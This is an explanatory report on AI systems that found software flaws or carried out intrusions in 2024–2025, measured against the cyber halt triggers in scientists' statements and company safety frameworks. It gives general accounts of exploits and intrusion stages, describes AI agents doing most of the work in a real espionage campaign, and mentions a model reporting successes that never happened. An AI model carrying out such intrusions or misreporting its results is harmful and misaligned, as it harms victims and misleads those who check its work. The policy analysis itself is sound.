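# AI-found software vulnerabilities and AI-run intrusions of 2024–2025, measured against proposed cyber triggers for halting AI development

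## Zero-days, AI agents and halt triggers

A halt trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which the makers of an AI model should stop training, developing or releasing it. Scientists and AI companies have proposed such triggers, and cyberattacks are a recurring subject. By the end of 2025, AI systems had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and one group of hackers had used an AI model to do most of the work in a series of real break-ins. No halt followed, but did any of these events meet a proposed trigger?

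Whether a proposed trigger has been met depends partly on its wording, because the triggers borrow terms from computer security that specialists use in more than one way. Some triggers also concern what a model can do, while others concern what it has done or what damage resulted.

### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do what it should not. *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a long-standing US centre for handling such flaws, defines the term more broadly as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy. Under that definition, a careless default setting can count as well as a programming mistake.

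Ferry is an invented program that companies run on a server so that customers can upload files. Each file starts with a short header that includes the length of the file's name. Ferry reserves 256 bytes of memory for the name, then copies as many bytes as the header specifies. The programmer forgot to check that this length is no more than 256 bytes. If a header gives a length of 4,000 bytes, the copy runs past the reserved space and overwrites whatever is next to it in memory.

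Ferry's maintainers do test for such mistakes by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. But Ferry verifies a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file, before it reads anything else. Random changes make the checksum wrong, so Ferry rejects nearly every test file before reaching the faulty line, and the flaw remains in the code for six years. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, described a similar difficulty with database queries, where most random inputs are rejected because they break the query language's grammar.

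Then somebody reads the code and notices the flaw. It is now a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about and so have not patched. Not everyone uses the term this way. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three definitions of "zero-day vulnerability". Under one, which comes from US government policy, a flaw is a zero-day while neither the maker nor the public knows of it. The two more widely used definitions require the flaw to become public, one before the maker hears of it and the other before a fix exists. Suppose the person who found Ferry's flaw reports it privately to the maintainers, who publish a patch before anyone else learns of it. The flaw was a zero-day only under the government's definition. A trigger that mentions zero-days without defining them is ambiguous in cases like this. One real case is a flaw that a Google agent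 found in the database engine SQLite in 2024, which was also reported privately to the developers.

An attacker who knows about a flaw also needs an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or cause damage. An oversized name will at first only crash Ferry. To take control, the attacker has to choose the extra bytes so that Ferry runs the attacker's commands instead of its own. Modern operating systems shuffle the layout of memory to make this hard, so the attacker may need a second flaw that reveals the layout. Causing the crash might take an afternoon, and building the exploit several weeks. A report that an AI system "found a vulnerability" may be based only on a crash.

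Ferry's finder chooses coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and the public later to minimize what attackers gain before a fix is in place. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The finder reports the flaw on day 2. By day 9 the maintainers have reproduced the crash and made it their top priority. By day 30 they have a fix, a single line that refuses any name longer than 256 bytes, and on day 45 they publish the patch with an advisory. Deployment is up to the companies that run Ferry, and on day 90 a third of them still have not installed the patch. These companies are now worse off than before the announcement, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was.

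The advisory carries a CVE number, the flaw's identifier in a public international catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisation with the most appropriate responsibility for the product, often its maker, gets the first opportunity to assign the number. CVE numbers are a convenient way to count what AI systems have found, but they are a poor measure for the proposed triggers. The catalogue excludes flaws planted on purpose for teaching or research, so it does not record a model's success in laboratory exercises that use them. A flaw can also receive a number without anyone having written an exploit or attacked anybody.

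If Ferry's maker had run a bug bounty, the finder might have earned money as well. BSA, a software trade association, defines a bug bounty as a formal program that gives finders incentives to report vulnerabilities, and notes that the terms typically require them to withhold publication. Online platforms handle the reports for many companies, but CERT/CC's *Case and Bug Tracking* notes that a company can use such a platform without paying for reports. In 2025 XBOW, an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, reached first place in a bug-bounty ranking.

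### From exploit to intrusion

An exploit for Ferry gives an attacker access to one server. An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network and whatever the intruder does once inside. MITRE, a US research organisation, sorts intruders' methods into fourteen categories, but four stages are enough to follow most intrusions.

Suppose a criminal picks an insurance company that never installed the Ferry patch. In the first stage, reconnaissance, the criminal scans the insurer's internet addresses and finds a server running an old version of Ferry. Next comes first access, when the criminal uploads the prepared file and can then run commands on that server. The server holds nothing of value except a settings file containing an administrator's password, which the criminal tries on other machines until one accepts it. Moving through the network this way is called lateral movement. In the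 last stage, exfiltration, the criminal copies the customer records to a computer outside the network.

The flaw was needed only for first access, and a stolen password would have worked just as well. In a June 2025 case briefly mentioned in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the intruder started from compromised VPN connections, the encrypted links that staff use to reach a company network from outside. An AI system can therefore take part in a serious intrusion without finding a new vulnerability, and vice versa.

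Attackers have used AI more at some stages of an attack than at others. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 percent had used AI to develop attack tools, mostly malware, whereas 6.5 percent had used it for lateral movement, which means moving between systems inside a victim's network. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic had caught and knew enough about to classify, so the percentages are a poor guide to cybercrime at large. The gap between the two uses is still wide enough to take seriously.

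### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in and produces text, so it cannot upload a file to Ferry or detect that the server has crashed. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal. The scaffold is the software around the model that makes this possible by giving it tools, memory and checks on its output.

For Ferry, the scaffold would send the model a task ("look for memory errors in this program") and a list of tools, such as a code browser and a debugger. The model requests a run of Ferry on a certain file. The scaffold runs it and returns the result, a checksum error, as new text. The model then requests another run on the same file with the checksum corrected. This loop continues until Ferry crashes or the budget runs out. A well-designed scaffold also reproduces the crash before accepting a reported flaw, because model output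 sometimes describes successes that never happened, as Anthropic observed in the espionage campaign.

What a model can do therefore depends partly on its scaffold. The group behind that campaign used about 30 attack techniques, and Guru and colleagues found that dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many. They still gave the group their maximum risk score, and they attribute the difference mainly to how its scaffold chained the techniques together. A developer who tests a model with a poor scaffold may underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

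Human involvement also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in February, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. That fairly describes the evidence at the end of 2025, but it was soon out of date. By June 2026, Guru and colleagues were describing a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

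### Capability, act and harm

A trigger can refer to a capability (the model could do something), an act (a model did it) or a harm (damage followed). These are easy to confuse, and the invented flaw shows why they should be kept separate.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model on a copy of Ferry before anyone has reported the flaw, using a machine with no outside connection. In 3 of 50 attempts, the agent finds the flaw and writes a working exploit. The developer informs the maintainers, who patch Ferry. The model has shown a capability, but nobody has attacked anyone or lost anything. Anyone writing a trigger has to decide whether 3 successes in 50 amount to "could", and how good a scaffold and how many hints the test allows.

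A year later, a criminal downloads a published exploit for Ferry and has an agent run it against the insurer. The agent gets in, an alarm goes off, and the insurer's staff disconnect the server before the criminal can copy anything. This time there is an act but almost no harm. The act proves some capability, since the agent was able to use another person's exploit on an unpatched server. It does not show that the agent could have discovered the flaw or entered a hardened target, meaning one that is patched, monitored and configured to resist attack.

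A different criminal might do the whole job by hand, steal the records and cost the insurer 40 million dollars, using a chatbot only to translate the ransom note. The harm would be large and an AI system would have played some part in the crime, but the episode would provide no evidence about the model's ability to hack. Anyone who writes a trigger based on damage therefore has to decide how much of the damage the AI system must have caused. Even a severe vulnerability causes no damage by itself. According to IEEE, the engineers' association, harm also requires someone able to exploit the flaw and a way to reach it.

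Evidence of capability, acts and harm becomes available at different times and to different people. A capability test can give warning before there are any victims, but the developer usually runs the test and holds the results. An act leaves traces in the logs of the developer and the victim. Harm comes last and is the easiest for outsiders to recognise, though in espionage it may be impossible to quantify. Some proposals combine these categories. For example, the cyber provision of the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from IDAIS, a series of meetings of AI scientists, concerns an ability but defines it by the losses that the attacks would cause.

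### Red lines, thresholds and triggers

A red line is a capability or action that, according to its proposers, no AI system should ever have or take, whoever builds it. Drawing the line does not settle who checks whether a system has crossed it or what happens if one does. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* addresses part of this problem by calling on developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines. If governments adopted this proposal, the burden of proof would fall on developers.

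A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in a developer's own safety framework, that triggers specified duties. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and noted that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. The duties need not include halting development. For instance, a company could promise to limit who may use a model and guard the model's files more closely once it can write exploits for flaws like the one in Ferry. If the model reached that threshold, the company could take both steps and begin sales the next morning without breaking its promise.

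A threshold is a halt trigger only if reaching it creates a duty to stop. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical, and only Critical includes an instruction to halt development. Halts also differ in scope. A company that withholds a finished model from customers may keep training the next one, and a pause by one company leaves its competitors free to continue. In a coordinated halt, several developers or states stop together.

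### The episodes of 2024 and 2025

- **2024, before October:** Team Atlanta found a flaw in SQLite at AIxCC, an AI security competition of the US defence research agency DARPA, as Google Project Zero recounts.
- **October 2024:** Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google, found an exploitable vulnerability in SQLite.
- **May 2025:** A researcher found an unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel with the help of an OpenAI model.
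- **Mid-2025:** XBOW reached first place in a bug-bounty ranking.
- **June 2025:** Anthropic identified a "vibe hacking" case, in which people directed its model Claude during intrusions.
- **September 2025:** Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work.
- **November 2025:** Anthropic published its report on the campaign and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

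## What the proposed cyber triggers say

The cyber triggers that existed when these episodes took place were all voluntary. Scientists wrote one, and AI companies wrote most of the others for their own use. A company's framework covers only its own models, so OpenAI's thresholds did not apply when hackers used Anthropic's Claude.

### Statements by scientists and governments

In March 2024, IDAIS scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on five red lines, including one on cyberattacks. It rules out any AI system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The scientists did not put a figure on "serious", define "autonomously", or specify how well defended the victim must be. An agent that emptied the accounts of companies with hardly any security would therefore cross the line if it acted without human direction and the losses were large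 enough.

The scientists left enforcement to governments. Governments were to register large models and training runs, and a country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found its AI rules up to standard. The aim was to prevent anyone from developing or deploying a system that crosses a red line. The scientists did not specify what a developer should do with a model found to have already crossed one.

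Two months later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had accepted voluntary commitments that included a halt but no cyber condition. Under the governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organisation would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless it reduces them. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The organisations could choose their own thresholds and had until the next summit, in France, to publish them. They also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which is a useful standard for judging the thresholds they later wrote.

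The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Cyberattacks appear in it only as a candidate for a ban. According to Briefly's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, the ban would cover the uncontrolled release of offensive cyber agents that disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer could build such an agent and keep it in-house without breaching the ban. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists cyber offence among the systemic risks that signatories have to assess. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

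### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI had set cyber thresholds before the Seoul summit in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, which graded models from Low to Critical. A model reached High if, with tools but no human help, it could find high-value exploits against hardened targets and develop proofs-of-concept showing that they work. OpenAI's example of a high-value exploit was one that takes over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything. A model also reached High if it could carry out a whole operation of this kind from a detailed strategy.

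Critical required working zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects". Taken literally, this meant that a model would stay below the threshold if there was even one program it could not exploit. A model could also reach Critical by devising a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and executing it from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

OpenAI rewrote both thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025. A model now reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model can reach Critical by either of two routes. OpenAI changed "all software projects" to "many hardened real-world critical systems" in one and left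 the other as it was. It was still using the new wording about critical systems in 2026.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and published three versions of them in sixteen months. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024) had two levels for cyber. A model reached the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with a "limited security posture". It reached the enablement level if it could help an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. DeepMind aimed to have the framework in operation by early 2025, so it was still being phased in when Big Sleep found its SQLite vulnerability in October 2024.

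Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) redefined both levels in terms of attackers' costs. The level for weakly secured organisations covered models that could drastically reduce the cost of a complete attack. The level for high-impact attacks covered models that could cut an attacker's overall costs or resources to a tenth or less. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.0 (22 September 2025) removed the level for weakly secured organisations. The only remaining cyber level covers models that give attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

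Meta started from the outcomes it wanted to prevent. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), dated 3 February 2025, lists three for cybersecurity:

- **Cyber 1:** an automated takeover, from start to finish, of a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection. Meta's example is a network that is fully patched and uses multi-factor authentication, which demands a second proof of identity besides the password.
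- **Cyber 2:** automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them.
- **Cyber 3:** widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. This needs no hacking, so it has little bearing on the episodes.

For each outcome, Meta describes a scenario that a model would have to make possible. Under Cyber 2, the model has to find and exploit flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, on average. It has to do this quickly, or for much less than the same service costs on the black market.

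Meta also requires that the model "uniquely enable" the scenario, which it defines as meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. On a literal reading, if two companies each had a model capable of the takeover in Cyber 1, neither model would uniquely enable it.

Anthropic had no cyber threshold in 2025. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May, and Anthropic lists no newer version until 24 February 2026. The policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. It put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities that needed more investigation, and gave examples such as discovering new chains of zero-day exploits and running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic committed to consult experts, run tests and consider limiting access to models with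 advanced cyber skills, but left the threshold to a future version. The attackers in both the "vibe hacking" case and the espionage campaign used Claude, so the only company framework that applied to their model had no cyber threshold.

### The elements of each trigger

The table breaks each trigger's wording into the elements that matter for judging an episode. "None" means the trigger has no condition of that kind.

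| Trigger | Discovery or exploitation | Autonomy | Targets | Size of harm | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | Carrying out attacks | "Autonomously", undefined | Any | Serious financial losses or equivalent | Regulators and an international audit, both only proposed | Nobody develops or deploys such a system |
| UK and Republic of Korea governments, May 2024 | Left to each company | Left to each company | Left to each company | "Severe risks" | Each company | In the extreme, no development or deployment |
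| OpenAI, High, December 2023 | Exploits, or whole operations | No human intervention; a detailed strategy is allowed for operations | Hardened | None | OpenAI's leadership | No release until mitigations lower the risk to Medium |
| OpenAI, Critical, December 2023 | Working zero-day exploits, or whole novel attacks | No human intervention, or only a goal given | All software projects, or hardened targets | None | OpenAI's leadership | No further development until mitigations lower the risk to High |
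| OpenAI, High, April 2025 | Discovery plus exploitation, or whole operations | Automation, as an example | Reasonably hardened, or any with operationally relevant flaws | None | OpenAI's leadership | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical, April 2025 | Working zero-day exploits, or whole novel attacks | No human intervention, or only a goal given | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | None | OpenAI's leadership | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguard standards |
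| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Whole attacks | Full, or help for an amateur | Weakly secured organisations, or high-impact targets | None, or "severe" attacks | Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whole attacks, or help with them | Full automation, as an example | Weakly secured organisations, or high-impact targets | None; the measure is cost | Google's governance bodies | A plan that may include a hold |
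| Google, September 2025 | Help with attacks | None | High-impact | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Google's governance bodies | Mitigations before external release; security for the model's files |
| Meta, Cyber 1, February 2025 | A whole intrusion | Full | A fully patched corporate network | Such as ransom or theft of critical secrets | Meta's senior managers | Stop development if Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
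| Meta, Cyber 2, February 2025 | Discovery plus reliable exploitation | Full | Popular, well-secured software | None | Meta's senior managers | Stop development if Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Exploit chains, malware or intrusions | "Enhance or automate" | None | "Destructive" attacks | Anthropic | Further assessment; no threshold |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Release of offensive agents | "Uncontrolled" release | Critical infrastructure | Disruption | Governments, if they agree | A ban, if they agree |

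In a variant of the Ferry case, a criminal gives an agent a published exploit for Ferry and the name of the insurance company, which never installed the patch. The agent does everything else by itself, and the stolen records cost the insurer 40 million dollars. This probably crosses the IDAIS red line, since most people would call the loss serious. It is also good evidence that the model meets DeepMind's 2024 autonomy level, which covered weakly secured organisations. But it is not evidence for OpenAI's Critical level or either of Meta's two hacking outcomes, because the agent used somebody else's exploit on an unpatched server.

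### Where the wording leaves room for argument

**Discovery.** A model that only finds flaws does not reach OpenAI's or Meta's thresholds, however many it finds. OpenAI's reason, given in 2023, was that the harm comes mainly from building an exploit and using it against a target. It said this when explaining its Low level, which suggests that discovery alone would not have raised a model even to Medium. The 2025 definition of High includes discovery, but only together with exploitation. In nearly all the good news about AI and software security, an agent finds a flaw and the maintainers fix it. Such a find counts only if the agent also built a working exploit.

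**Autonomy.** Suppose a person picks the target, then approves the agent's plan at four points during a two-day intrusion. On a strict reading, the agent did not act "without human intervention", and a single approval would be enough to keep a model below that part of OpenAI's Critical level. A looser reading is based on the purpose of the thresholds. In explaining its Medium level in 2023, OpenAI described executing a cyberattack as a scarce skill that people generally learn from experience. Approving a plan takes much less skill than carrying it out, so an attack with four approvals may be nearly as good evidence of the model's ability as one with none. The looser reading seems to fit the thresholds' purpose better, but the strict reading is closer to their wording, and a company deciding whether to halt its own development has an obvious reason to prefer the strict one.

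High is less demanding on this point. In December 2025, OpenAI said the level includes models that can "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". A human could be in charge of such an operation throughout. Alongside this explanation, OpenAI warned that it was now planning as though each new model could reach High, as reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

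OpenAI does not define "hardened", "many" or "critical systems". A large bank may have constant monitoring, strict access rules and one forgotten server that nobody has patched for three years. If an agent gets in through that server, experts could disagree about whether it broke into a hardened target. "Many" is just as unclear. Working exploits for five widely used industrial control systems might seem like many to the people who run power stations, but still cover only a small fraction of the critical systems in use.

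Meta's wording is easier to check. An investigator can check whether a target was "fully patched" and, in principle, the price comparison with the black market. A month of expert work is at least a quantity, although nobody can measure it precisely for a flaw that a model has already found. But Meta also requires that the model uniquely enable the scenario, which makes the trigger much harder to check because someone would have to establish that no other model could have done the same.

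**Success rate.** OpenAI uses the word "can" throughout its definitions without specifying a success rate, so it is unclear whether 3 working exploits for Ferry in 50 attempts would qualify. That may be enough for an attacker who can try 50 times unnoticed. Meta specifies "reliable" exploitation in Cyber 2, so the same result would count for less there.

**Harm.** OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It would take at least 5,000 thefts like the one from the insurer to reach even 200 billion dollars. Nobody has yet suffered a loss on that scale, but a model can reach High or Critical without severe harm occurring. OpenAI uses the definition to decide which capabilities to track and which risks its safeguards have to reduce.

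Google's September 2025 version, by contrast, includes harm in the threshold. Expected harm is a forecast that combines the likelihood of attacks with the damage they would do, and Google gives no figure for "severe scale". An outsider who knew exactly what a Google model could do might still be unable to tell whether it had reached the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

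Under every company framework, the company decides whether its model has reached the threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Internal governance bodies make the decision at Google, and senior managers make it at Meta. All three companies allow for advice from outside experts, but none gives them a vote. None of the companies can decide from a test score alone. OpenAI calls its determination a "holistic judgment", Google writes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and Meta considers the science too weak for definitive numerical measures of how much a model helps an attacker.

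### What a company has to do once a model qualifies

The triggers' consequences differ even more than their conditions. Reaching OpenAI's High level causes at most a short delay. The company has to protect the model's files, put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model externally, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale.

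If a model reaches Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development", but only "until we have specified safeguards and security controls standards" for models at that level. OpenAI had no such standards in April 2025, so a Critical model at that time would have triggered a halt. Once OpenAI has written them, the framework requires sufficient safeguards during development instead of a halt. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. If the update includes the missing standards, the halt might never take effect.

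A halt until safeguards are ready gives OpenAI a reason to prepare them early, and there would be little point in stopping if the safeguards worked. But the company both writes the standards and decides whether they are good enough. An outsider would have to trust that a standard written under pressure to resume training was as strict as one written in advance.

Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not develop a model further if its risk was still Critical after mitigations, except to make it safer. A forecast of Critical risk was enough to trigger the rule. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, a new prompting technique leads the company to expect Critical cyber risk within six months, once a new model finishes training. The company stops training that model until mitigations are in place that would keep the risk at High or below. A rule based on forecasts has the advantage that it can take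 effect before the dangerous model exists. In the 2025 version, a forecast of Critical risk still calls for extra safeguards during development, but OpenAI attached the words "halt further development" to reaching the threshold.

Each of Google's three versions restricts development less than the one before. In May 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that if a model passed its warning tests before mitigations were ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold, or else add protocols such as more precise tests. In the February 2025 version, the response plan "may involve" a hold. In September 2025 Google stated that mitigations against misuse were "required only for external deployment, not further development". A company can therefore keep training a model that has passed the cyber level without adding safeguards against misuse until it releases the model externally. Google must still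 secure the model's files against theft meanwhile, or judge the existing security adequate. It justifies modest security at this level by arguing that defenders would also benefit from automation and that stricter measures would hold back innovation too much.

Meta's promise to "stop development" does not guarantee a lasting halt, although it sounds as strong as OpenAI's, because Meta may revise the condition after a model has fully met it. The promise applies when a model uniquely enables a scenario in Meta's framework and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the deployment it has planned. Meta then pauses and investigates whether another barrier stands between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds new scenarios to the framework and reassesses the model. The model can then drop to High, a level at which Meta does not release it but may keep developing it. There is some logic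 to this reassessment, since breaking into one corporate network is far from a catastrophe.

None of these company promises amounts to a coordinated halt. Only the international proposals aim at common limits for all developers, which governments would have to put into effect.

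## AI systems that found unknown vulnerabilities

How much the vulnerabilities that AI systems found in 2024 and 2025 count towards the companies' thresholds depends on whether the system could also build a working exploit and how much of the work people did.

Research on exploitation by AI agents is slightly older than these finds. In 2024, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois published experiments in which agents exploited known flaws after reading public descriptions of them. In a follow-up, teams of agents exploited flaws without being given descriptions. The researchers called these flaws zero-days, although they were already public and new only to the agents.

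### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

Big Sleep is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero. Its agent was running on Gemini 1.5 Pro when it found the SQLite flaw in October 2024. The agent's tools included a code browser to look up functions in SQLite's source code and a debugger to run SQLite on a chosen input and inspect the result.

The team used variant analysis, starting from a known bug or a recent change and looking for similar mistakes nearby. The team collected recent changes to SQLite, discarded the trivial ones, and gave the agent the programmers' description of a change and the altered lines. The agent then searched the current code for related problems. Google Project Zero considered this a better fit for language models than an open-ended search because the starting point removes much of the ambiguity. It also noted that attackers find manual variant analysis cost-effective.

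The flaw was in a SQLite function that did not allow for a special column number. SQLite normally numbers columns from zero, but it uses −1 for a row's built-in identifier. If a query filtered on that identifier, the function calculated a position of −2 in a short list and wrote a value there. That position is before the start of the list, so the write damaged a neighbouring pointer, a stored memory address that the function was about to use. Programmers call this a stack buffer underflow. The stack is the memory where functions keep their temporary data.

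The agent first suspected a different function from the one at fault. It tried to adapt a test that came with the code change, but the test needed an extension missing from Google's copy of SQLite. It searched the code for a substitute and chose a built-in feature that generates a table of numbers. A query using that feature crashed SQLite, though not for the reason the agent had suspected. The agent then explained the crash accurately and gave a one-line query that reproduced it.

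The agent's query crashed Google's copy of SQLite by setting off an internal check that stops the program when a value is out of range. Ordinary builds leave such checks out. The researchers tested what would happen in a build without them, saw that the pointer would be damaged, and judged the flaw likely to be exploitable. They did not publish an exploit.

Fuzzing had missed this flaw, which is surprising because SQLite's developers test their software heavily and a single line could trigger the flaw. Part of the reason was how people had set up the tests. OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, tested SQLite without the number-table feature. Another test setup contained a version of the function from before the flaw. A third could have reached the faulty code, but hardly anyone seems to have used it. Google's team ran that kind of test for 150 CPU-hours and did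 not find the flaw.

That is a modest amount of fuzzing, about nine hours on a 16-core machine. The team thought a fuzzer built for this target would probably be at least as effective as its agent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent could find a flaw that existing tests missed, but weak evidence that agents were generally better than fuzzers.

The developers fixed the flaw on the day Google reported it, before it appeared in any official release. An exploit for it would therefore not have counted towards OpenAI's Critical level, which refers to "real-world critical systems". The flaw could be called a "zero-day" because the maintainers had not known of it, but people usually use that term to warn that attackers could strike software already in use. "Previously unknown vulnerability" is a better description, and Google used similar wording when it claimed the first public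 example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software.

### A hundred runs on the Linux kernel

In May 2025, security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. People were already using the flawed code. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes an experiment with no scaffold and no tools. The model read code and wrote reports, so it was not an AI agent and could not test its own claims.

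Heelan started with a use-after-free flaw he had already found by hand. In this kind of flaw, a program frees a piece of memory but later uses it as though it still held the old data. An attacker who puts other data there in the meantime may be able to take control. To test whether o3 could find the same flaw, Heelan gave it about 3,300 lines of relevant code, a short explanation of ksmbd, and instructions to look for use-after-free flaws and avoid false alarms.

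He ran this test 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66, and raised false alarms in 28. These figures add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering all the commands that ksmbd accepts. It found the original flaw only once in 100 runs. But another of its reports described a flaw Heelan had not known of, in the code that handles logging off. Two connections can share one login session. If one logs off while the other is still working, ksmbd frees the user's data even though the other may still need it. The flaw became CVE-2025-37899.

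Heelan estimated the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. Someone therefore had to read dozens of plausible but wrong reports and recognise the right one, which takes considerable expertise. He had also pointed the model at the right area. The new flaw involved the same piece of user data as the old one, and he had specifically asked for that type of flaw.

In a reply to a commenter, Heelan argued that it wouldn't matter if 99 percent of the output were nonsense, as long as it could be checked automatically. That seems right for crashes, because a program can run the input and detect whether it causes one. With such a check, a success rate of 1 in 100 makes finding a bug more expensive but doesn't demand more skill. In May 2025, however, Heelan was checking the output himself.

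According to o3's report, an attacker could use the flaw to run code inside the kernel. Heelan did not demonstrate an exploit. To build one, an attacker would need to make the two connections collide within a short interval, place suitable data in the freed memory, and get past the kernel's other defences.

### A flaw that only attackers knew

In July 2025, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had discovered another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which was "known only to threat actors" and at risk of being exploited. He believed it was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

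If this account is right, attackers already had the flaw while it was a zero-day, unknown to the maintainers. It is less clear how much credit the agent deserves, because Google said that Big Sleep worked from leads from its threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers. Those leads might have been as vague as a rumour that somebody had an SQLite exploit, which would have left the agent most of the work, or as precise as the name of the faulty function, which would have left it very little.

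According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, Google refused to share further technical details. The SQLite flaw could corrupt memory when a query contained more calculated terms than there were columns. SQLite's developers had fixed it in version 3.50.2, released in late June. SecurityWeek knew of no reports that attackers had exploited any SQLite flaw in the wild. The US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities did not list one either, but it is incomplete and would not include an attack that was prevented.

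The public evidence supports the claims that the flaw was real and that it was fixed, but only Google's statement supports the claim about attackers. Google did not say that Big Sleep had written an exploit. If attackers had one, it would be evidence of their ability, not Big Sleep's.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested how much a system could do without human help. In August 2024, DARPA reported that the teams' systems had found 22 planted flaws in the semifinal and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). They also found one real bug, in SQLite. Seven of the 42 teams went on to the final in August 2025.

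According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of the final planted flaws in real open-source programs, writing most of the flaws by hand so that language models could not simply remember them. Some tasks presented a whole program and others a recent change to one. In each task, a system could submit a patch, an input that triggered a flaw, or both. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

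People had done a lot of work beforehand. The teams spent up to two years designing their systems and used three unscored practice rounds to find and fix faults in them. The organisers also supplied harnesses, small programs that feed inputs to a chosen part of the software. The systems therefore didn't have to work out how to run each program, and the harnesses also gave them clues to where a flaw might be.

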